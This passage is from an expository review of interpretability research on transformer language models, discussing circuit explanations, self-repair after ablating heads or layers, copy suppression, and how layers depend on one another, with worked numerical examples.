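where w_in = (1, 0, 1) describes how the input sets the hidden units and w_out = (0, 2, 1) how they set the output. The product of the first two factors is 1 for the misleading direction and also 1 for the third unit, so the algebra treats them alike. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles, which makes the distinction artificial in this example. In GPT-2 small, a rotation of this kind would have to mix the activations of the MLP layer with those of the residual stream. The distinction is more meaningful there because these are separate parts of the model.

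### Whether several descriptions can all be true

People who defend circuit research can accept most of these results without concluding that circuits are unreal. Méloux and colleagues make a version of this argument themselves. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, with different underlying entities but the same predictions. Scientists also explain the same thing in several ways, for different purposes or at different levels of detail. A description of GPT-2 small in terms of heads need not conflict with one in terms of neurons.

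Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such easy cases by fixing both the behaviour and the kind of explanation. Even so, some of the conflicts they count may be mild. The invented neuron with activations of 0, 1 and 2 counts how many inputs are 1, and the OR-gate and AND-gate readings each capture a different part of that count. They conflict only if someone claims that the neuron is nothing more than one of those gates. Similarly, when either head A or head B is enough to supply the signal, it is true that each can supply it but false that the model depends on A.

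For researchers who want a single explanation, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose choosing the most concise one that is faithful enough for a given purpose. They require an explanation to reproduce both what each part does and the final output, and they treat faithfulness as relative to a set of inputs. Méloux and colleagues doubt that conciseness is enough to decide between explanations, and ask whether a quite different explanation should be dismissed for having one more component. A rule for choosing one explanation can still be useful, even if it doesn't show that the others are false.

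This defence works better for the weak circuit account than for the strong one. Even if a second circuit can perform the task, the name movers still copy "Mary" and the S-inhibition heads still reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. The strong account adds the claim that the behaviour fails without a particular set of components. A second circuit that shares none of those components, and still works in the model when they are removed, would refute that claim.

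## What happens when an important head is removed

The three name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit raise the logit of the correct name, "Mary", more than any other heads in the circuit. But Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating all three changes that name's original lead of 2.57 logits by only 0.28. The eight backup name movers compensate for most of the loss. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times the sum of the damage from ablating each alone.

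The name movers and backup heads are less distinct than their names suggest. Rushing and Nanda observed that the backup heads sometimes copy names on more varied text even when no head has been removed. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads also began to copy names. Both groups therefore respond to the same input, and something written to the residual stream between them normally suppresses the backup heads.

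### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* reports similar behaviour in a larger model on a different task. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token with its total effect, which they measured by replacing the layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts (resample ablation).

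For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It should usually be larger, because ablation removes the direct contribution and can also remove information that later layers use.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every layer's direct effect again during the ablated run. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Several late MLP layers also lowered the top token's logit less after the ablation than they did in the intact model. The researchers call this lowering erasure.

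Total compensation is the sum of the changes in all later layers. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. After ablations at layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed. It had little relation to direct effects in the early layers, which contribute almost nothing directly, or in the last few, which have few later layers to compensate for them.

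The name "Hydra effect" describes only part of this response. Attention layers supplied most of the response to ablations at earlier layers, but after ablation at layer 23, nearly all of it came from MLP layers erasing less. The study's best statistical fit therefore describes reduced erasure and provides little evidence about heads taking over from one another.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text. They defined

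self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit after ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 3.0 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by 1.2. Then ΔDE is −3.0, and self-repair is −1.2 − (−3.0) = 1.8, or 60% of what the head contributed.

The replacement output can also have a small direct effect. If it adds 0.2, ΔDE is −2.8 and self-repair is 1.6. Self-repair is also a net figure. A value of 1.8 could mean that later components added 2.5 to make up for the head while others, which needed its output, contributed 0.7 less.

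Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated each attention head of Pythia-1B in turn, using a million tokens of its training data. Many heads showed partial repair on average. The same was true in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. Because a typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, they compared models on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was greatest. Repair was common in later layers on these tokens too, though usually incomplete.

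Self-repair varies a great deal between tokens, which the averages don't show. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of several heads in Pythia-410M. Some tokens showed almost no repair. On others, repair exceeded the direct effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. One head had large direct effects that were not clearly related to the loss from ablating it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

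At least three mechanisms could produce the 1.8 in the example. The table gives contributions to the right token's logit before and after ablation.

| Source of repair | Ablated head | Responding part | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup head | 3.0 → 0 | 0 → 1.8 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 15.0 → 13.8 |
| Erasing neuron | 3.0 → 0 | −1.8 → 0 | 13.8 → 13.8 | 15.0 → 13.8 |
| Normalisation | 3.0 → 0 | none | 12.0 → 13.8 | 15.0 → 13.8 |

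Only the backup head replaces what was lost. The erasing neuron stops cancelling a contribution that no longer exists, and normalisation magnifies what remains.

### Normalisation and erasing neurons

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the length of the vector. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the vector, S falls to S′, and every remaining contribution counts for more. For a head with only the final normalisation after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

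Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

The last row of the table corresponds to a ratio S/S′ of 1.15, since 0.15 × 15 − 1.15 × 3 = −1.2. A ratio of 1.02 would repair only 0.24.

For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been increasing that logit before it was removed.

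Rushing and Nanda estimate normalisation's share at around 30%, but the figure is unreliable. They describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of self-repair. In the example, those would be 0.9 and 0.54 logits respectively. They also clipped each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging. If three tokens in ten had shares above 100% and the other seven had shares below zero, the average would be exactly 30%, even though no token had a share close to that. They acknowledge the problem and treat the figure mainly as a sign that the mechanism exists. Rescaling can widen the top answer's lead, but it cannot restore an answer that has lost first place, because it multiplies all the logits by roughly the same factor.

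Erasure can be traced to individual MLP neurons. When a head in Pythia-160M was ablated, the neuron that made up for the most of the head's lost effect had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and now lowered it less. In a similar test on Llama-7B, for more than 40% of the tokens examined, the top neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

Selecting neurons after seeing which responded most makes the repair look more concentrated than it is. About 40% of the neurons in the layer changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out, so the top few can add up to more than the layer's total repair. The neurons that respond most also vary with the text, and in the Pythia test no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. So a few neurons may do most of the repair on a given prompt, even if no small set does so across prompts.

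### Why refinement predicts repair

If later layers reduce whatever error remains, removing a head leaves them a larger error to reduce. Suppose each layer closes 20% of the gap between the current logit and its target, and removing the head widens that gap by 3.0. The extra gap shrinks to 2.4 after one layer, then to 1.92, 1.54 and 1.23. Four layers have recovered almost 1.8 logits without a backup for this particular head. The gradient-alignment result described earlier is consistent with this explanation, but it does not show that updates grow when the error does.

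Under this simple model, every remaining layer would share in the repair, repair would never exceed 100%, and any useful head would be repaired. The evidence counts against all three predictions. In the Chinchilla example, one attention layer supplied nearly all of the attention response. Repair exceeds 100% on many individual tokens. Rushing and Nanda also informally observe that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired.

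One proposed explanation is that heads act on signals about which tasks still need doing. For example, an early component writes a signal that a name needs copying, and several heads are able to copy it. The first head to do so also writes a signal that the task is done, which keeps the others inactive. If an experimenter removes that head, the original signal remains and the next head copies the name.

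To test for "job done" signals, a head's output was added back into the residual stream that the same head reads. One head in GPT-2 medium then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added, as expected if its output acts as such a signal. But other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of the two effects.

The task-based version shares much with the circuit account, because its heads have particular jobs and communicate through particular signals. It keeps one idea from refinement, that heads in several layers can do the same job. It resembles the OR gate from the previous section, except that the first head also suppresses the second.

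### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain some of the repair without assuming that another head replaces the removed one. They studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the model's two negative name movers. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict another "love" because the word has already appeared. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

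The weights fit this description. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 96%, a query representing a predicted token matches most strongly with the same token in the context. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and this preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's output over general web text. This is unusually good evidence of specialisation because it covers varied text as well as one task.

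In the indirect-object task, ablating the name movers leaves the negative name movers with less to suppress. To work out how much repair this accounts for, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution before ablation, x(c), with its contribution afterwards, y(c). Head c's share is

(y(c) − x(c)) / Σ (y(i) − x(i)),

summed over all later heads i. The two negative name movers accounted for 39%. Other heads went from little or no negative contribution to a positive one, and the researchers found that these backup heads work by a different mechanism.

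Copy suppression is partly an alternative to the refinement explanation and partly an example of it. The head has a specific job that researchers can read from its weights, which is to correct overconfident predictions. Rushing and Nanda therefore consider the discovery consistent with refinement.

### Training and unfamiliar states

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, so the effect does not require it. They conjecture that ordinary training occasionally breaks components and so favours robust networks, as dropout does, but they did not test this.

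Further training can change how much the model compensates for a removed head. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracks head 9 in layer 9 during fine-tuning on the indirect-object task and reports that self-repair for this head grew steadily until a sudden shift. Part of the growth could come from an increase in the head's direct effect. For example, if repair stays at 60% of the direct effect, it rises from 1.8 to 3.0 logits when the direct effect rises from 3.0 to 5.0.

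Self-repair could also be an artefact of the experiment. Ablation can produce combinations of activations that no text would produce, and training does not optimise the model's behaviour on them. Rushing and Nanda originally assumed that self-repair served some purpose, but the normalisation effect made them more cautious.

Repair evidently also happens when heads are damaged but not deleted. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of selected heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit numbers, which engineers do to save memory. The heads kept working, but less accurately. Ten of them together lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, while the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54. The researchers made the rounding deliberately crude, so these figures do not describe normal practice.

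### Repair in later models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues also ablated heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, and the output fell by less than the lost direct contributions in both. They divided the difference into three parts, so that

harm = D − R − B − N,

where D is the lost direct contribution, R the reduction in copy suppression, B the change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N the effect of normalisation. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, total repair was 0.97 logits, of which R supplied 0.32 and B 0.51. Beyond 20 heads, B was at least twice R.

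They then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they removed heads, or only weakened the last one, until the total direct contribution removed was about 0.8 logits. The table splits B into contributions from attention heads and MLP layers. A negative harm means the correct name's lead grew.

| Model | Lost (D) | Copy suppression (R) | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation (N) | Harm |
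|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models repaired all of the loss or more, while the two largest repaired about a third. Copy suppression also accounted for most of the repair at 410 million parameters but none at 1 billion, where other heads accounted for all of it. This supports Rushing and Nanda's view that no simple rule covers every model, even within one family.

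The results also fit poorly with refinement as a general explanation. The 12-billion-parameter model has more components that could correct an error than the smallest model, and 36 layers rather than 24, yet it corrects less of the same loss. But the response is spread across more heads in large models. One head accounted for 90% of the positive attention response at 1 billion parameters, compared with 34 heads at 12 billion. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in so many heads may partly cancel, but they did not test this. These results all come from one task with templated sentences.

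Smaller models do show something like a late correction when nothing is damaged. In the four Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, the logit lens shows the right name's lead over the wrong name rising above its final value and then falling. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues propose that copy suppression develops to correct this overshoot, and copy suppression and the overshoot broadly rise and fall together during training. But the overshoot appears only when the right name is compared with the wrong one. When they compared the right name with the average token, its lead peaked at the final layer in every model.

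### Replacement or release

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They propose that later components are already sensitive to a component before it is ablated, and that ablation only reveals this sensitivity.

They asked four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these core neurons gradually between their values on the two statements. If a neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then setting it to v gives a dose of

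λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′).

A dose of 1 is the intact model, 0 is neutral between the two statements, and −1 is a full swap.

On this scale, ordinary ablation, which sets a neuron to zero, gives inconsistent doses. The dose is −1 if the two activations are 4 and 0, but −5 if they are 6 and 4. Zeroing the same neuron on many prompts therefore applies a dose that varies from prompt to prompt, which may account for some of the noise in self-repair.

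For doses between 1 and −1, Ahmad and colleagues found that a later component's contribution to the verdict lay close to a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γ · λ.

They fitted each line to three doses and then predicted two more, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these slopes were negative, meaning those components contributed more as the core signal weakened. Where they checked, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change.

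A component can have a negative slope even if it seems idle in the intact model. If its contribution is own + γ × dose, with own = 0.9 and γ = −0.9, it contributes 0 at dose 1, 0.9 at dose 0 and 1.8 at dose −1. Someone running an ablation study would call it a dormant backup that had become active, though the same formula describes it at every dose. Ahmad and colleagues could test ten circuit heads in GPT-2 small. The contributions of seven followed a straight line as the dose changed, and all seven slopes were negative.

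As with the pooled layer-by-layer curves, the average could be a straight line even if the backup switches on abruptly at a different dose for each statement. Fitting each statement separately would show whether it does. The researchers also chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other components. They accept that a component with no sensitivity in the intact model could still switch on under ablation.

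The result fits refinement in one respect, since error correction would produce a negative slope. But several of the components opposed the verdict even when it was correct, which looks more like a constant check on confidence than a step towards the right answer.

### Ablation as evidence

Ablating either of two heads might lower the correct token's logit by 0.1, even if one head contributes 0.1 and the other contributes 3.0, of which later components restore 2.9 after the ablation. A small ablation effect therefore does not show that a component was idle. Lad and colleagues' finding that models keep working when whole layers are removed is ambiguous for the same reason, since later components may compensate for the loss of some layers that matter in the intact model.

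Rushing and Nanda think that searches for circuits can usually tolerate self-repair. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they may still rank near the top even after heavy repair. But a search could miss the name movers, since removing all three reduces the correct name's lead by only about a tenth.

Comparing a component's direct effect with the effect of ablating it is a quick first check. A more thorough method is to freeze later components at their values from the intact run so that they can't compensate. When Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues froze the main backup heads in Pythia-12B, the harm from ablation rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, and freezing the suppression heads as well raised it to 1.02. That is more than the 0.85 logits lost directly, so the original ablation probably also disrupted components that relied on the missing heads, and repair hid this disruption.

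Freezing can trigger further repair. At 1 billion parameters, freezing the one main backup head increased harm by only 0.10, although other heads had supplied 1.11 logits of repair. Harm reached 0.82 only when the suppression heads were frozen too, probably because they had begun to compensate for the blocked backup. The share of repair credited to each mechanism therefore depends on which others are frozen. Freezing also combines activations from two different runs, so the problem of unfamiliar states remains. To limit it, Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor fixed.

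Joint ablation removes the main component and its possible replacements together. Testing every pair among GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 ablations and would still miss larger groups. Gong and colleagues instead start from a known set of heads and measure how much each other head's ablation effect grows once that set is removed. If removing a head changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model but by 1.4 after the set is removed, that head is probably a backup. Removing an irrelevant head has almost no effect in either case.

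Starting from the three name movers, this method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Starting from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, it did so only 40% of the time, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not only on how much damage their removal does. In eight other models, adding the heads it found made circuits more complete than adding random sets of the same size. That is a much easier test than recovering known backups, and the method requires someone to identify the main heads first.

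## Whether later layers build on earlier ones

Trained networks tolerate having a layer removed or moved surprisingly well. If each layer needed the results of the layers before it, such a change should disrupt everything that follows. Self-repair may explain some of this tolerance, but many layers may also never have depended on each other. Researchers have therefore looked for more direct signs of dependence, such as whether harder problems take more layers.

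### Deleting layers

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, explained the robustness of residual image networks by counting paths. With two blocks, f₁ and f₂, the output for an input x is

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)).

In a residual network with two blocks, information can pass through both, only one, or neither, which makes four paths. Each extra block doubles the number of paths, and deleting a block halves it. When Veit and colleagues deleted 10 of a network's 54 blocks, the error stayed around 20%, although only about a thousandth of the paths remained. (They wrote a millionth, which seems to be a mistake.) Error rose smoothly as they deleted or shuffled more blocks, as it would in an ensemble of networks that gradually lost members.

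Some paths may be more useful than others, and counting them doesn't capture this. Deleting the previous-token head from the A B C A example would also leave half the paths, but the induction head could no longer find B.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeated the deletion test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial, since removing any other layer barely raised perplexity. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections produce a similar ensemble in language models. They also propose that the layers fall into four stages.

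| Stage | Proposed work | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Joins fragments into words and names | Early heads attend more to the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint |
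| Residual sharpening | Removes features and candidates that are no longer useful | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower them. If the stages are real, later layers build on earlier ones, but mostly from one stage to the next. Neighbouring layers within a stage could swap positions without much harm. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap, and that particular kinds of token may go through them differently.

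Their evidence for a committee of neurons is also fairly weak. They trained probes on 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to detect whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that read several neurons did better than probes that read one. But a probe with more inputs will usually do better, whether the neurons are redundant or each respond to different words.

### Same job or separate jobs

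Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, ran harsher tests on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They altered a growing block of middle layers without retraining the model and measured its performance on five benchmarks. From least to most harmful, the changes were:

1. running the layers in parallel on the same input, averaging their outputs, and feeding the average back in, for three rounds
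2. running the layers in random order
3. running them in reverse order
4. running them in parallel for one round
5. skipping them
6. replacing them all with copies of the centre layer

Running a layer out of order works better than removing it, so the layer must be able to use a state that it never received in training. Replacing the middle layers with copies of one layer was by far the worst option, and accuracy soon fell to chance. This suggests that the middle layers do different jobs, since otherwise the copies should have worked about as well as the originals.

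The three kinds of test separate possibilities that deletion alone confuses.

| If the layers… | Delete one | Swap two neighbours | Replace many with copies of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| do the same job | Little harm | Little harm | Little harm |
| do separate, independent jobs | Harm only where the model needs that job | Little harm | Severe harm |
| each need the previous layer's result | Severe harm | Severe harm | Severe harm |

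For most middle layers, the results match the second row best. The earlier example, where each prompt needed only one of five layers, also fits that row. Swapping two of those layers would change nothing, and deleting any one would do the same modest harm on average, even though each is needed for different prompts. Robustness to a missing layer therefore does not show that the layers do the same job.

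The copying test is weak because repeating any layer many times can push the state too far. If the centre layer adds 0.5 to the logit of "Rome" each time it runs, 12 copies add 6. Such an overshoot would count against the idea that each layer corrects the state in proportion to the remaining error, but it would not prove that the neighbouring layers do something else. Replacing a single layer with a copy of its neighbour would be a less disruptive test.

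Sun and colleagues ran the parallel layers in rounds because some layers might contribute only after others have done their part. Repeating did help, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in parallel. But this may be an effect of the averaging. If u₁ to u_M are the updates from M layers that all receive the state h, the average output is

h + (u₁ + … + u_M)/M.

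With ten layers, each contributes only a tenth of its usual update, so restoring the full amount takes about ten rounds. The number of rounds would grow with the number of layers even if no layer depended on another. Summing the updates instead of averaging them would remove this problem.

### Mathematics and the choice of test

Mathematics is the usual exception to this robustness. Csordás and colleagues report that Gromov and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), removed half of a model's layers with no significant effect on MMLU, but that the result did not extend to maths. In most of the experiments by Sun and colleagues, scores fell fastest on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on science exam questions, and more slowly on common-sense tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends more on the order of the layers, as it would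 if later layers used intermediate results from earlier ones.

At least part of the difference may come from the length of the solutions. Models normally solve GSM8K problems by writing out their working, so one wrong token can spoil the answer. If a damaged model gets each token right 99.5% of the time and the solution has 200 tokens that must all be right, it solves only 37% of the problems. The same damage would lower accuracy by half a percentage point on multiple-choice questions that each depend on one token. A steep fall on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence about dependence between layers.

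Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, show that whether a layer seems dispensable depends partly on how researchers get and score the model's answers. They removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU. When they scored the models by the likelihood of the listed answers, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. When the models had to write an answer to the same questions, removing middle and deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially.

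Which layers matter most also depends on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, looking up a value in a list of key–value pairs depended almost entirely on the first few layers, whose removal lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B was sensitive to the removal of particular layers, including 6, 23 and 35, and accuracy fell by more than 50 points in the worst cases. Within layer 35, removing certain individual heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most others had little effect.

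Song and colleagues call these "reasoning heads". The result is clear evidence that the heads are necessary for the task, but the name may overstate their role. Layer 35 is the model's last, so no later layer can compensate for a missing head. The heads might also do something simpler that every written solution requires, such as producing the right digit once the model has computed it.

### Dependence between layers in Llama 3.1 70B

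Csordás and colleagues measured more directly how much later layers depend on earlier ones, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Most of their results come from only 10 random GSM8K problems, though the main patterns also appear in other Llama models and in most of the Qwen models they tried.

They began by comparing the length of each layer's update with the length of the state on entering the layer:

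‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖.

The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, then dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Some decline is normal, because the state grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, the ratio would be about 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80. That decline is too gradual to produce a sharp drop.

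The cosine between each update and the state changed sign at about the same depth, from mostly negative in the later part of the first half to positive in the second half. Csordás and colleagues interpret the negative values as layers erasing existing features and the positive values as layers strengthening them. They point out that this measure can miss new features. For example, if the state is (10, 0) and a layer adds (−1, 3), the cosine is −0.32, which would be read as erasure, although 90% of the update's squared length is in a new direction, perpendicular to the state.

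To test whether layers depend on each other, they skipped one layer and recorded how much the updates of later layers changed. If layer l normally adds u(l) and adds ū(l) when an earlier layer is missing, the change is

‖u(l) − ū(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖.

They kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a model may need a deep computation only rarely. A low value therefore means that no token in the sample showed a strong dependence, but a high value might come from a single token.

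Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed the updates from later layers much less than skipping one in the first half did, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much. The layers in the second half are therefore important to the prediction, but they do most of their work independently of each other.

Csordás and colleagues describe this work as refining the final probabilities, in the weak sense of making many additions to one prediction. Such independence can be consistent with self-repair, in which later components respond to the loss of an earlier one, because the measure covers the whole update. A change of 1 in an update of length 10 counts as only 10%, but if it points towards the right token, it can restore much of that token's lost logit.

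### Information for later tokens

A layer's output can also affect predictions later in the text through attention. Csordás and colleagues tested this by skipping a layer only up to a chosen token and measuring the effect on predictions after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on these later predictions, except for a few layers near the top. They conclude that these layers do not produce intermediate results that the model reuses.

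The design of a transformer guarantees part of this drop in effects on later tokens. The last layer's state at one position cannot influence the internal state at any other position, because no attention layer comes after it. A layer near the top has few later layers that could use its output. But layer 45 has 35 layers after it, so the design does not explain why the effects almost vanish from the middle layers onwards.

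The same model also shows signs of circuits. For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues removed the earlier layer's contribution from the later layer's input and left everything else unchanged. This measures the earlier layer's direct effect on the later one, excluding effects that pass through the layers in between. When they looked only at effects on later tokens, a few pairs stood out, including some whose layers were far apart. They interpret these as mechanisms that work across several layers and tokens, such as induction heads. The method works with whole layers, so it identifies where such a mechanism could be but not which heads it uses.

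Specialised circuits and gradual refinement can coexist because most pairs of layers may be nearly independent while a few are closely linked. Researchers who averaged over all pairs would not see these links, and those who studied a single circuit would not see how unusual they are.

Qwen 3 32B was an exception to the general pattern in which the first half of the layers composes and the second half refines. Its early layers hardly built on each other's results from previous tokens, and information from across the text came together only from about layer 40. A single layer then carried most of the accumulated features forward.

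### Whether deeper models do anything new

Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models and, after controlling for width, still found that deeper models scored better. The extra layers might perform new kinds of computation, or they might divide the same work into smaller steps.

To find out, they trained linear maps to predict the internal states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The models have 48 and 28 layers, so comparing every layer of one with every layer of the other took 1,344 maps. The error for each was

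‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖,

where f is the map. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the small model best predicted the middle of the large one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model is more likely a stretched version of the small one than a model that performs entirely new computations.

The experiment supports the claim that work happens in a similar order in both models. It is weaker evidence that the large model does nothing new, because the best match may still be poor. If the error at some layer were 0.3, the map would have missed 9% of the squared length of the state, and that part could contain new features. Any two models that first assemble words and later choose tokens would also tend to match by relative depth. Csordás and colleagues used only this pair of models because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. They say others should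 check the result on deeper models.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem in steps and each step needs the result of the one before, longer problems should involve later layers. Csordás and colleagues summarised this with a depth score,

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l),

where e(l) is the importance of layer l, measured by its effects on later tokens. They compared MATH problems at different difficulty levels and MQuAKE questions with different numbers of hops, using 20 random examples at each level. (A hop is one step in a chain of facts, such as going from a person to that person's employer.) The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of hops.

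They also replaced the state of one prompt token at a time with an uninformative average. In a simple sum given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens stopped mattering at about the same depth, near the middle of the model. This counts against the idea that the model adds the numbers one after another through the layers, because the later numbers should then have mattered for longer. But replacing a token's state has no effect once other positions have copied its information, so the test shows only when the information has left that position. The model may keep using it in later layers.

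The depth score is an average position, so it does not change if the range of important layers widens by the same amount in both directions. In a five-layer model, the score is 3 if only layer 3 matters and also 3 if all five layers matter equally. The score also counts only effects on later tokens, so it leaves out any extra computation at the position that produces the answer.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, largely agree with Csordás and colleagues. They studied Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on common-sense questions (HellaSwag), GSM8K, and the harder AIME maths competition. They defined "effective depth" as the layer where the model moves from building features to refining its prediction, and located it in three ways. The first was to find where the cosine changes from negative to positive. The other two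 used the logit lens to find where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and where the overlap with the final top five tokens first exceeds 0.3.

| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B Instruct, 48 layers | Cosine | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| | KL divergence | 40 | 41 | 42 |
| | Top-five overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 32B Instruct, 64 layers | Cosine | 43 | 46 | 43 |
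| | KL divergence | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| | Top-five overlap | 61 | 60 | 60 |

Effective depth was a fairly constant share of total depth across model sizes, and it did not increase in models that had learned to write long chains of reasoning. Hu and colleagues infer that these models reason better because they write more steps, not because they do more with each token.

The measures place the transition at different layers, as much as 18 apart in the 14B model. They can also be unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. In one 1.5B reasoning model, the KL measure places the transition at layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME.

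Their figures also show a small difference between tasks. By the cosine measure, the transition comes later on GSM8K than on HellaSwag in 7 of the 12 models, and earlier in only 2. It does not shift consistently between GSM8K and AIME, although AIME is much harder, so the difference between GSM8K and HellaSwag may reflect the kind of text rather than its difficulty.

### Family stories with one-token answers

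Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, thought these tests might be too loose to detect a change, so they used short family stories in which they could control the number of steps, or hops. A two-hop story might read "Anna has a son called Ben. Ben has a sister named Clara. Therefore, Clara is Anna's", and the right next token is "daughter". They generated 100 test stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops.

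Single-token answers avoid averaging over the many easy tokens in a long solution, which can hide the extra layers that difficult tokens need. Suppose routine tokens need 40 layers and difficult ones need 60. If 5% of the tokens in an easy solution and 10% in a hard one are difficult, the averages are 41 and 42 layers, a difference of only one layer.

This criticism applies more to Hu and colleagues than to Csordás and colleagues, who used the largest effects. But the largest effect may have little room to rise on harder problems, because an easy problem with a long solution can already contain one token that needs many layers. Difficulty labels can also mislead, since a competition problem may need a clever idea or a longer written solution without needing more steps at any one token.

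Curth and colleagues used the logit lens and found that most of the smaller pretrained models began to favour the right answer at the same layer, however long the story was. These models were poor at the task, so the result is weak evidence about how a capable model would use its layers. In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the answer began to emerge several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones.

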